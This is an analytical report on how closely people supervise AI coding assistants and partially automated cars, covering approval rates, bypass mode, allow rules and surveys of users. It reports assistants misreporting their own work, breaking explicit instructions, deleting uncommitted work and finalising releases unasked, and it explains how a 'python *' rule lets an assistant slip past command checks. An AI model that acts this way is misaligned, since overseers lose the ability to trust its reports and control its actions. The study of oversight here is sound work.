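Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warned that this estimate is not directly comparable with its own measure of the autonomy users give. METR also estimated that the model would succeed at tasks of this length only half the time, which gives programmers good reason to keep checking on it.

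Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A fall in interventions therefore doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention, because the assistant may need less correction.

### Human involvement on harder tasks

The same study examined Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic cannot reliably link API requests into sessions, so it sampled individual tool calls, which are actions such as editing a file or running a command. Claude read each call with the surrounding conversation and estimated how complex the task was and whether a person was involved.

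It found a person involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Claude labeled the calls, and when researchers checked its labels, it was nearly always right that nobody was involved but sometimes found a person where there was none. Both figures are therefore upper bounds.

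Anthropic offers two explanations for the fall from 87% to 67%. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the assistant more independence. Automated testing may also contribute. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions in its sample came from security evaluations, which often have no user to involve and which set tasks like searching for unknown flaws. A company may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The fall is therefore weak evidence about how closely an ordinary programmer watches difficult work.

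### Bypass mode and "don't ask again"

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, where the user doesn't approve individual actions. The figure does not separate sessions in a sealed container, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode, from sessions on an ordinary laptop. The share of users who work this way may differ from 25%, because heavy users start more sessions.

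Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). This figure combines people who switched off every prompt with people who only once told Claude Code to stop asking about a project's tests.

According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a command in Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same project. When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, for example, the prompt offers "yes" and, just below it, an option to stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`.

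### Why an interpreter rule permits nearly anything

The broadest common allow rules are for interpreters, such as Python and Node.js, which are programs whose job is to run other programs.

The rule `python *` matches any command that starts with the word "python". Claude Code compares the text of a command with the rule and approves the command if they match. If the assistant joins a second command to an approved one, Claude Code checks each separately, which gives some protection against abuse of this matching. But it does not check what a Python program will do once it starts.

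The assistant can therefore put a short program on the command line after the word "python", and that program can delete a folder, upload a password or run any other command. A rule that blocks the shell's delete command would not prevent the deletion, because Python has its own functions for deleting files. The assistant could also delete a folder by mistake, for example by running a clean-up script with the wrong folder name.

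Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules, but does not specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If the latter, the shares of all active users would be about half as large.

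| If the 5% and 43% are shares of | Rule-makers with near-unlimited rules | All active command-line users with near-unlimited rules |
|---|---|---|
| All active users | 48 ÷ 49.5 = 97% | 48% |
| Users who created a rule | 48% | 0.48 × 49.5 = 24% |

The wording fits the top row slightly better, but that reading would mean that almost everyone who wrote rules had written at least one broad one. The figures show only that between a quarter and a half of these users had approved nearly anything in advance.

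UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of these, 14.5% had a rule for Python, 14.4% had one for Node.js and 2.6% allowed the assistant to open a shell directly. One file can contain several of these rules, so the share with at least one of the three is between 14.5% (if they overlap completely) and 31.5% (if they don't overlap at all).

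These files come from people who had saved permissions, so they should be compared with the users in Anthropic's count who had created rules. UpGuard's range is closer to 48% than to 97%. However, UpGuard counted files rather than people, while Anthropic's count includes someone with five projects even if they have only one broad rule. UpGuard also published its figures in January, five months before Anthropic's count, so they can't settle the question.

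Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that blocked anything. But some of the permissions that worried UpGuard are less dangerous than they look. For example, UpGuard found that 29% of files allowed `find`, a search command that can also delete files or start other programs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a general rule for `find` does not cover those uses, and Claude Code still prompts the user for approval in Manual mode.

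Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI set Codex, the company's coding assistant, to automatically approve every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the flag `--yolo`, which removes the approval checks. These users work for the company that makes the tool, so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain their choices.

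### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Anthropic had earlier reported 93% in an undated article. That article discusses Claude Opus 4.6, which was available by February 2026, and presents auto mode as new, so it dates from between early 2026 and August.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people click without reading. But the rate also depends on how many of the requested actions are safe. If 1% are dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99%, which is more than real users approve.

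In general, let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

People refuse harmless commands for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach. In a set of 1,000 prompts of which ten are dangerous, very different reviewers can therefore have the same approval rate:

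| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Catches about as few as Anthropic's paid testers | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |
| Catches nothing | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

If dangerous prompts are rare, the approval rate doesn't show that users miss them. But if 5% of prompts were dangerous, users who refused 3% of all prompts would miss at least two fifths of the dangerous ones.

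Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 took place within a sandbox, a restricted area where Codex needs no approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. Fatigue cannot explain that rate, because the reviewer is software. Yet in separate tests it refused about 90% of synthetic cases in which an assistant did something harmful that the user had not intended.

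In an Anthropic experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Despite its artificial setting, the experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, because Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous and could count how many the testers refused.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% of prompts is also ambiguous, though it means refusals fell by more than half. Users may have grown less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. The people answering prompts may also have changed, as others moved to bypass mode or auto mode.

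Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. The rate for plans is more informative, because people who approved by reflex would not reject so many. But the difference in rates doesn't measure a difference in attention, because a plan contains many decisions, any of which could be wrong, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A request to run the tests gives the user much less to disagree with.

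### Recordings from outside the companies

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions with several coding assistants between January and September 2026. The 589 users were open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that publishes a transcript of each session alongside the code, and they knew that others could read their sessions. About 16% of the sessions came from the project that develops Entire. About 69% of the sessions involved Claude Code, and the figures for turn length and for the rates of interruptions, questions and pushback cover only those sessions.

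| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% |

Both studies found that most turns are short and a few are very long. Baumann and colleagues found a stable interruption rate over eight months, but they tracked it by date and not by the user's experience, so their finding neither confirms nor contradicts the rise that Anthropic reported. In Anthropic's data, Claude stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, but in SWE-chat it asked questions less often than users interrupted, in about 3% of turns. The two studies may count questions differently.

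Users who refuse very few individual actions may still object to many of the results. After a turn ended, users objected in about 46% of prompts by correcting the assistant, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Adding interruptions brings the total to 50%. An AI model labelled these responses and agreed with human experts in only 79 of 100 test cases, so the 46% is approximate, but the true figure would have to be far lower for these users to seem passive.

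Baumann and colleagues also divided sessions, this time from all the assistants, by who wrote the code that developers committed (saved to the project's history). They call a session "vibe coding" if the assistant wrote at least 99% of that code. To look for security problems, they scanned the code before and after each commit with Semgrep, which searches for known insecure patterns, and counted the new warnings.

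| Coding mode | Share of sessions | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrote all the committed code | 25% | 0.12 |
| Human and assistant both contributed | 34% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 41% | 0.47 |

Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. The category is based on who wrote the code, regardless of who checked it, so a programmer who reads every line and finds nothing to change is still vibe coding. Users in these sessions did exercise some choice, leaving out about 27% of the lines the assistant produced. They also pushed back about as often as users in the other modes.

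The difference in security warnings is less solid than it looks. A single Semgrep rule, about a setting in GitHub's automation files, produced a third of all the warnings. The rate across all commits was 0.13, which is so close to the human-only rate that vibe-coded commits can have supplied only a small share of the lines scanned. If *v* is that share, and every other line came from human-only commits, then

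0.12(1 − *v*) + 0.47*v* = 0.13,

so *v* is about 3%. Allowing for rounding, it could be as high as 6%. The 0.47 therefore depends on relatively little code, and a few huge human commits full of harmless material could have lowered the human-only rate.

If the difference is real, it fits well with the pushback results. Users can see and report a broken button, but a security flaw usually changes nothing on the screen, so someone who judges the work by trying it out may never notice it.

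*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the study is only partly independent of that dataset. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with Cursor, Copilot and other assistants. An AI model searched the transcripts and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the assistant had done.

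In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including some where an assistant deleted uncommitted work or finalised a software release without confirmation. Severity is difficult to judge from a transcript, and the model's ratings matched the expert labels only 64% of the time.

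Tang and colleagues also report that fewer than a tenth of the episodes, 1,504 in all, had a visible resolution. The developer had to correct the assistant explicitly in 91% of these, while the assistant corrected itself in only 3%. These percentages partly result from the method, because the study included an episode only if the developer had objected. Tang and colleagues therefore could not find mistakes that nobody noticed, and neither could the MIT researchers who started from moments when drivers switched Autopilot off.

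In 23% of episodes, the assistant had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a failing feature worked. That share grew over time, even as the rate of episodes per turn fell. This is the most worrying finding for people who supervise by results, because the assistant's closing summary is the easiest result to check, and a user who reads only the summary would miss these errors.

Developers objected less often to command-line assistants (0.05 episodes per turn) than to assistants in a code editor (0.13). Fewer objections could mean fewer mistakes or less scrutiny. When command-line assistants caused damage, it more often extended beyond the code, either to external services (8% of damaging episodes, compared with 2% in editors) or to the wider project, for example through a commit to the wrong branch. Command-line and editor users also chose different assistants and tasks, so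 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closer supervision.

### Cursor, Copilot and Codex

Usage figures for other assistants mostly measure how much work people delegate and seldom cover approvals. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and outside academics, found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone running that many agents can't follow every action as it happens and has to check results, answer prompts as they arrive, or not check at all.

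The amount of work to check is also growing. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start of 2026 and June. At Cursor, AI edits per developer nearly tripled from January, and the median pull request (a set of changes proposed for a shared project, usually so that others can review them before merging) more than doubled in size.

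The share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. An automatic commit only saves the changes, and the developer can still read them before merging, or reverse them. The figure therefore doesn't show that 40% of developers no longer personally check the code, which is how Gergely describes it in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents, which work on remote computers, suggest that some checking happens, since only 59% to 67% of them are merged. But those figures don't show whether people read and rejected the rest, abandoned them, or saw them fail automated tests.

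Evidence is scarcest for GitHub Copilot. Only 366 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied are identifiably from Copilot, and the study's results don't include how often Copilot users approved actions.

### Has supervision disappeared or moved?

The rise in automatic approval could mean that programmers have stopped supervising, or that they now supervise plans and results instead of single actions. Supervising plans and results is reasonable if someone actually checks the results, since programmers can undo many mistakes afterwards.

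There is good evidence that users still direct the work. In a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimates that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, with about five for users whom Claude rated as novices at the task and about 12 for experts. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verifiably successful result in 15% of cases, compared with 4% for novices. Delegating more is therefore not simply a novice's mistake, although earlier research on automation found that experts become complacent too.

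Baumann and colleagues found another sign that people pay attention to plans. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the assistant's last action was to present a finished plan, although presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of its actions. Users often stopped the assistant just before it began changing code.

Formal plans are rare, however. The SWE-chat data contain about 1.3 for every 100 user prompts (2,966 plans and about 229,000 prompts). Users also agree on plans in ordinary conversation, but the 39% rejection rate applies to a small part of what they do. Choosing a plan also doesn't mean checking that the assistant followed it. In more than a third of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, an assistant broke an explicit instruction.

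Reviewing actions afterward works best for mistakes that are visible and reversible, and the high rate of pushback suggests that programmers catch many of those. It works poorly for hidden mistakes such as security flaws, and it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an assistant that takes 200 actions a day would average 1.6 irreversible ones. Coding may involve fewer irreversible actions than other uses of the API, but a broad allow rule or bypass mode removes the user's last chance to stop them, so supervision of these actions has probably been mostly lost rather than moved to a later stage.

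The most useful way to test this would be to track individual mistakes and record whether someone caught them at the approval prompt, while the assistant was working, during review or only after the code was in use. If supervision has moved to a later stage, people who switch to auto-approve should catch mistakes later but still catch about as many before the mistakes do harm. If it has disappeared, they should catch fewer. Companies would need to follow the same users before and after the switch, or assign the setting at random, because people who choose auto-approve differ from those who don't.

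Approval rates would be informative if companies reported them separately for dangerous and harmless actions. A careful user should refuse dangerous actions far more often than harmless ones, while someone clicking by reflex should refuse both at about the same rate. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in people's real projects, with their consent, would measure the difference under more realistic conditions than a paid study.

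Companies could also report interruptions for auto-approved sessions only, along with how long users took to respond to a bad action. To measure later review, an editor could record whether the user opened the changed files before committing them, and for how long. SWE-chat does not include reading time, and even this measure would show only that the code was on the screen, not whether the user understood it.

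## What users say they believe and do

Cameras can record that a driver looked away, and logs can record that a programmer approved a command, but neither shows what the person was thinking. A driver who watches films on the motorway may believe that the car needs no supervision, or may know that it does and take the risk. Clearer information might change the habits of a driver who is mistaken. It would do little for a driver who already knows the rule, and a fine or stricter monitoring is more likely to work in that case. Most of the evidence on which explanation is more common comes from surveys, interviews and users' own videos.

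### Drivers who feel comfortable not watching

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports an IIHS phone and online survey of regular users of three Level 2 systems.

| System | Users surveyed | Must the driver hold the wheel? | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | 200 | No | 53% |
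| Autopilot (Tesla) | 202 | Yes | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan and Infiniti) | 202 | Yes | 12% |

According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), these users said they were more likely to eat, text or do other things unrelated to driving with the system on than off. Some also read, watched videos or groomed themselves. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reports that Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to say the system let them do such things both better and more often.

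With about 200 people per system, the figures for Super Cruise and Autopilot each have a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. The true gap between them could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points, but chance cannot explain the gap between either of them and ProPILOT Assist.

The survey measured comfort, so the 53% is not the share of Super Cruise users who misunderstand their car. A driver can feel comfortable looking away because they think the car allows it, or because they know it doesn't but nothing has gone wrong so far. The survey also covered only regular users. Owners who distrust a system tend to leave it switched off, so the share among all owners is probably lower.

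Mueller and colleagues concluded that a system's design seems to shape how people see and use it, but warned that the three groups of owners also differ. Cadillac buyers may have been more willing to trust the technology before they drove the car.

One design difference that may explain the results is how the system responds when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, which covers another survey of owners, reports that Autopilot and Super Cruise stop centring the car in its lane when the driver turns the wheel, while ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise stay on. This difference fits the results in the table better than the rule about hands does, because Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both require hands on the wheel but their users gave very different answers. Drivers may learn not to steer if their small corrections switch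 the system off. But the three systems differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible.

### What a name suggests

The product's name is another possible cause. In 2019 IIHS surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems. Each driver was given the names of two systems, chosen at random, without the maker or any description, and said whether particular behaviours would be safe while using each one, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*.

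Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or less for each of the other four names, including "Super Cruise", according to SlashGear's *Car Assistance Tech Like Autopilot Is Misleading Says Study*. People were also much more likely to think "Autopilot" made it safe to read a book or text. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* reports that 6% thought they could take a nap.

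Each person was asked about two of the five names, which gave roughly 800 answers per name, so the 15-point gap is well beyond sampling error. Because IIHS assigned the names at random, the gap must come from the names and not from differences between the people asked. The 6% is less reliable, since it represents about 50 people and a few respondents in any survey answer carelessly or as a joke.

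This is good evidence that a name can mislead somebody who knows nothing else about the product. Owners also have the manual, the car's warnings and months of driving experience, and the two IIHS surveys suggest that these influence them more than the name does. Among people unfamiliar with the systems, fewer thought they could let go of the wheel with "Super Cruise" than with "Autopilot", yet Super Cruise users were at least as comfortable as Autopilot users with treating the car as self-driving. If names were the main influence on owners, Autopilot users should have been more comfortable. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to expect that renaming a system would change how experienced owners behave.

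### Autonowashing and Tesla's defence

Liza Dixon, who researches how people use automated vehicles, coined the term "autonowashing" in 2020, by analogy with greenwashing, for claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a product needs. Critics who use the term argue that such claims lead people to trust partially automated cars too much, so they watch the road less and some of them crash.

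Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, applied the argument to Tesla. He said that people were dying because of "misplaced confidence" in Autopilot, according to NBC News' *Federal regulator finds Tesla Autopilot has 'critical safety gap'*. But the remedies he suggested, restricting Autopilot to the roads it was intended for and monitoring drivers better, would work whatever the driver believed.

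Plenty of evidence shows that Tesla has sent mixed messages. In 2024 an NHTSA official, Gregory Magno, told the company that its public statements implied that its cars could drive themselves. One of his examples was a video on Tesla's website of a man driving with his hands on his knees, with a caption saying that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", as quoted in ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. Tesla had also reposted the story of a driver who could not be expected to supervise his car because he was having a heart attack. He used Full Self-Driving to travel 13 miles to an emergency room, according to IBJ.

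In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, senators wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted Full Self-Driving with misleading safety statistics, and that these "may shape how drivers use" it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A driver who has read that the system is far safer than a person could reasonably conclude that their own supervision adds little.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla in 2022 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla responded to the ruling by saying that no customer had come forward to complain, which is a weak defence because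 someone who wrongly believes a claim has no reason to complain about it. But the ruling does not show how many drivers Tesla misled or whether the wording changed how anyone drove, because the department only needed to establish that the wording was likely to deceive people.

Tesla's broader defence is based on its instructions to drivers. It asks them to hold the wheel, give the road their full attention and "be ready to take over immediately", according to FOX 5 NY's *Is this Cybertruck driver asleep at the wheel?*. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* notes that the Model Y manual repeatedly tells the driver to supervise, and that Tesla's support page says the car can drive "almost anywhere" under the driver's supervision. The product's name has included "Supervised" since 2024.

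These instructions make it hard for an owner to claim ignorance of the rule, but they do less to correct a false belief about what the car can do. A driver can know that Tesla requires supervision and regard it as a formality that protects the company in court, a view close to the one in the caption about "legal reasons." The case of the San Antonio driver, who understood BlueCruise's limitations according to the NTSB, shows that even an owner who takes the warnings seriously may stop watching. Marketing probably contributes to over-reliance, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers could test this directly by showing new owners different advertisements and then recording how they drive.

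### Videos of sleeping drivers

In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about people sleeping in moving Teslas. An NBC News investigation had identified 43 videos that appeared to show this, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

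In a letter about sleeping Tesla drivers, a House Democrat asked for written answers by 30 September on what data NHTSA had on inattention and drowsiness in crashes since January 2024, how well Tesla's cabin camera worked when drivers obstructed it or wore sunglasses, and what findings would lead to a recall. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla, the Transportation Department and NHTSA did not immediately comment. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* predicted that the letter would achieve little, because such letters alone rarely get a federal agency to act.

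Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Tesla had reportedly begun showing to drivers, which recommends Full Self-Driving (FSD): "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." He distinguished this from suggesting the system to an alert driver who has briefly drifted out of lane. A drowsy driver is less able to supervise, and FSD depends on supervision. Letting the car steer may be safer for a tired person who is going to drive anyway, as Tesla could argue, but the message could also encourage people to set out tired.

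The videos are good evidence that some people sleep, or come very close to it, while a Tesla drives them, and police reports support this. In November 2026 the Ontario Provincial Police stopped a Model Y in Ottawa and charged its driver, whose eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel, according to the officer. Canadian police caught other drivers asleep with Full Self-Driving on that year, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026). NBC News also found 13 cases in which drivers were fined for dangerous use of the system, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

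The 43 videos can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because a video is counted only if somebody films the driver, posts the result and leaves it online for a journalist to find. Nobody knows what fraction of episodes meet those conditions. The videos would represent 430 episodes if the fraction were one in ten, and 430,000 if it were one in 10,000. For scale, NHTSA's current investigation of Full Self-Driving covers about 3.2 million cars.

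The 17 videos from 2026 make up 40% of the total, although the year was only two thirds over. These figures don't establish rapid growth, because more people may now have the software, more may think such a clip will attract viewers, and older clips are more likely to have disappeared.

Drivers who fall asleep are also much easier to film in a partially automated car. In an ordinary car, they drift out of lane within seconds and either wake up or crash. When the car is steering, they can stay asleep long enough for a passing motorist to film them. Even if drivers fell asleep equally often in both kinds of car, nearly all the videos would show cars with automation. The videos therefore cannot show that automation makes people fall asleep, though they do show that it lets them sleep longer.

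In many clips, it is unclear whether the driver is asleep. On a Friday afternoon in August 2025, motorists in slow traffic in Oakland filmed a woman in a moving Tesla with her head on a pillow. She was wearing sunglasses, according to The Star's *Sleeping at 104.6kph?* (2025), so they could not see her eyes. Footage shot through a side window also doesn't show whether the car is using Autopilot, which mainly keeps it in its lane, or Full Self-Driving, which also handles junctions and traffic lights. The difference matters to anyone deciding which product to fix.

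Some clips are staged. InsideEVs' *‘Tessie Always Got My Back’* describes a video by a nurse who appeared to be asleep on her way home from a night shift, with a caption thanking her self-driving car. Viewers noticed that she was blinking and had apparently been holding the camera, and she replied that her eyes were open. When a commenter said this was illegal and dangerous, she asked how driving on Full Self-Driving could be illegal. Using it is legal if the driver supervises, so her question does not show whether she thought sleeping was allowed. The staged video is not evidence that anybody slept, but it can still reveal something about attitudes because it presents sleeping on the way home as a benefit of owning the car.

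### Programmers who review code but not actions

Developers who use a coding assistant can supervise both the code it produces and the actions it takes along the way, such as running commands or reading files. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both in August and September 2026, asking how carefully they reviewed the code and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review.

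| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| All | 64% (130 of 203) |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed less of it carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Reported no incident or concern | 43% (20 of 46) |

Careful code reviewers did slightly better than everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reading the code does not make up for approving actions carelessly, because a command that deletes a database or sends a password elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

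The 64% figure is broad, however. A developer who carefully checks deletions but approves internet access without close review counts towards it, and that is a sensible way to work on many projects. Respondents were more cautious about some actions than others. Only 21% often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for using the internet and connected services.

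The individual percentages suggest that the habit is concentrated in certain people. Suppose that approving one type of action carelessly had nothing to do with approving another. Even if every type had the lowest rate, 21%, the share of developers who often did it for at least one of the seven would be

1 − 0.79⁷ = 81%.

The actual figure was 64%, so some developers must approve several types of action without close review, while about a third approve none that way. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in how much autonomy developers gave their assistants across 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

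Surprisingly, developers who knew about an incident were less careful than those who didn't. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used assistants, the odds of careless approval were still 2.8 times as high among those aware of an incident (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). This makes it less likely that the association arose only because heavy users both hear about more incidents and grow more careless. Some developers may have learned about the danger by approving something they shouldn't have. Others may have decided that watching the assistant and interrupting it works better than reading prompts, as 57% of all respondents said they had.

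Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot separate these explanations or show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. But it is evidence against the idea that careless approval comes mainly from ignorance of the risks. Further evidence against that idea is that the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

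Wu and colleagues had serious trouble getting genuine answers. They offered six dollars for a valid response and kept 203 of the 583 submissions they received. Five of the rejected submissions came from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models, and another included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The researchers rejected 251 more because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes.

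Any fake answers left in the data could distort the results. Random answers would weaken associations, which could make code review and action approval look less connected than they are. People who ticked "yes" to everything would appear both aware of incidents and careless with approvals, which would create a false association between the two. Excluding 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types of action did not change the result about incidents. The main results also went in the same direction among respondents from Prolific, a paid research platform, none of whom finished suspiciously fast. This makes the lack of a strong link between code review and action approval fairly believable, but not the exact percentages.

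### How trust, deadlines and consequences change scrutiny

Salerno and colleagues examined why the same person reads one prompt and skips another. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then based a survey on the recurring answers. Of the 115 people who took it, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

The possible consequences of an action most clearly influenced how cautious users said they were. About 77% said that they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 70% said that they watched an assistant more closely when the work was important or risky. Nearly everyone was more willing to allow actions that only read data, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Users also stated some firm limits, with 62% saying that they would never give an assistant access to sensitive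 data and 56% saying that they would never give it full administrator rights.

Trust, by contrast, made some users less careful. After an assistant had performed reliably several times, 32% paid less attention to it, and 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Laboratory research on automation would predict this learned trust. Another interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about assistants, which is the reverse of the association in Wu and colleagues' survey.

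Time pressure could lead developers to skip careful review. A senior developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work described letting the assistant generate it, reading none of it, testing that it ran and shipping it. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Both understood what a permission prompt was for. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped the assistant's explanation of its reasoning because they were short of time, were tired or had too much to read.

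Users' descriptions of their own care aren't quite consistent. In the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. So at least 22% of respondents said they paid close attention but didn't say they read carefully. Some may check only the file name or the first words of the command and consider that enough.

Even the 48% looks high, given that Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If half of the testers had read carefully, and careful reading were enough to recognise such a command, the group should have stopped about half of the commands. The testers had little at stake, which may explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that people overestimate how carefully they read, or that reading a technical command often doesn't reveal the danger.

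Recruitment could bias the results in either direction. Salerno and colleagues found respondents through professional contacts, social media and Reddit communities. People who volunteer for an unpaid survey about permissions probably think about permissions more than most. They may be more careful than the average developer, or may have had a bad experience they wanted to talk about. Respondents also chose from prepared lists, so leaving "less careful over time" unticked doesn't mean they disagreed with it.

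### Mistakes, knowing misuse and reasonable shortcuts

Drivers' behaviour can show what they know without anyone asking them. Electrek reports that Tesla owners have draped a folded banknote over the cabin camera or worn sunglasses to defeat its eye tracking. A driver may wear sunglasses for other reasons, but one who covers the camera knows that the car is checking for attention and wants to avoid the check, so another reminder to stay attentive would be useless.

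Programmers are often mistaken about what their assistant does and what they have allowed it to do, rather than about whether they should supervise it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% believed that they fully understood what their assistant did, yet 63% had sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed. Almost half of the interviewees, who had longer to think about the question, admitted that they understood it only partly or not at all. One had approved an action expecting one result and got another. A developer who would never knowingly let an assistant read passwords has already done so unknowingly if they have saved an allow rule for Python. Better information could correct this mistake, for example if the tool explained what such a rule allows when the developer saves it.

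Users' firm statements about their limits also don't predict their behaviour well. In Yan's experiment, some participants broke rules they had set for themselves in advance. They may have forgotten the rules, changed their minds or failed to recognise an action the rules covered, and only the last of these involves a false belief.

Much of what these surveys count as careless is neither a mistake nor misuse. A programmer working in a sealed environment who approves routine commands without reading them is right that little can go wrong. Level 2 drivers have no such protection on public roads. The 64% of developers who skip close review and the 53% of Super Cruise users therefore cannot be compared as if they showed the same failing.

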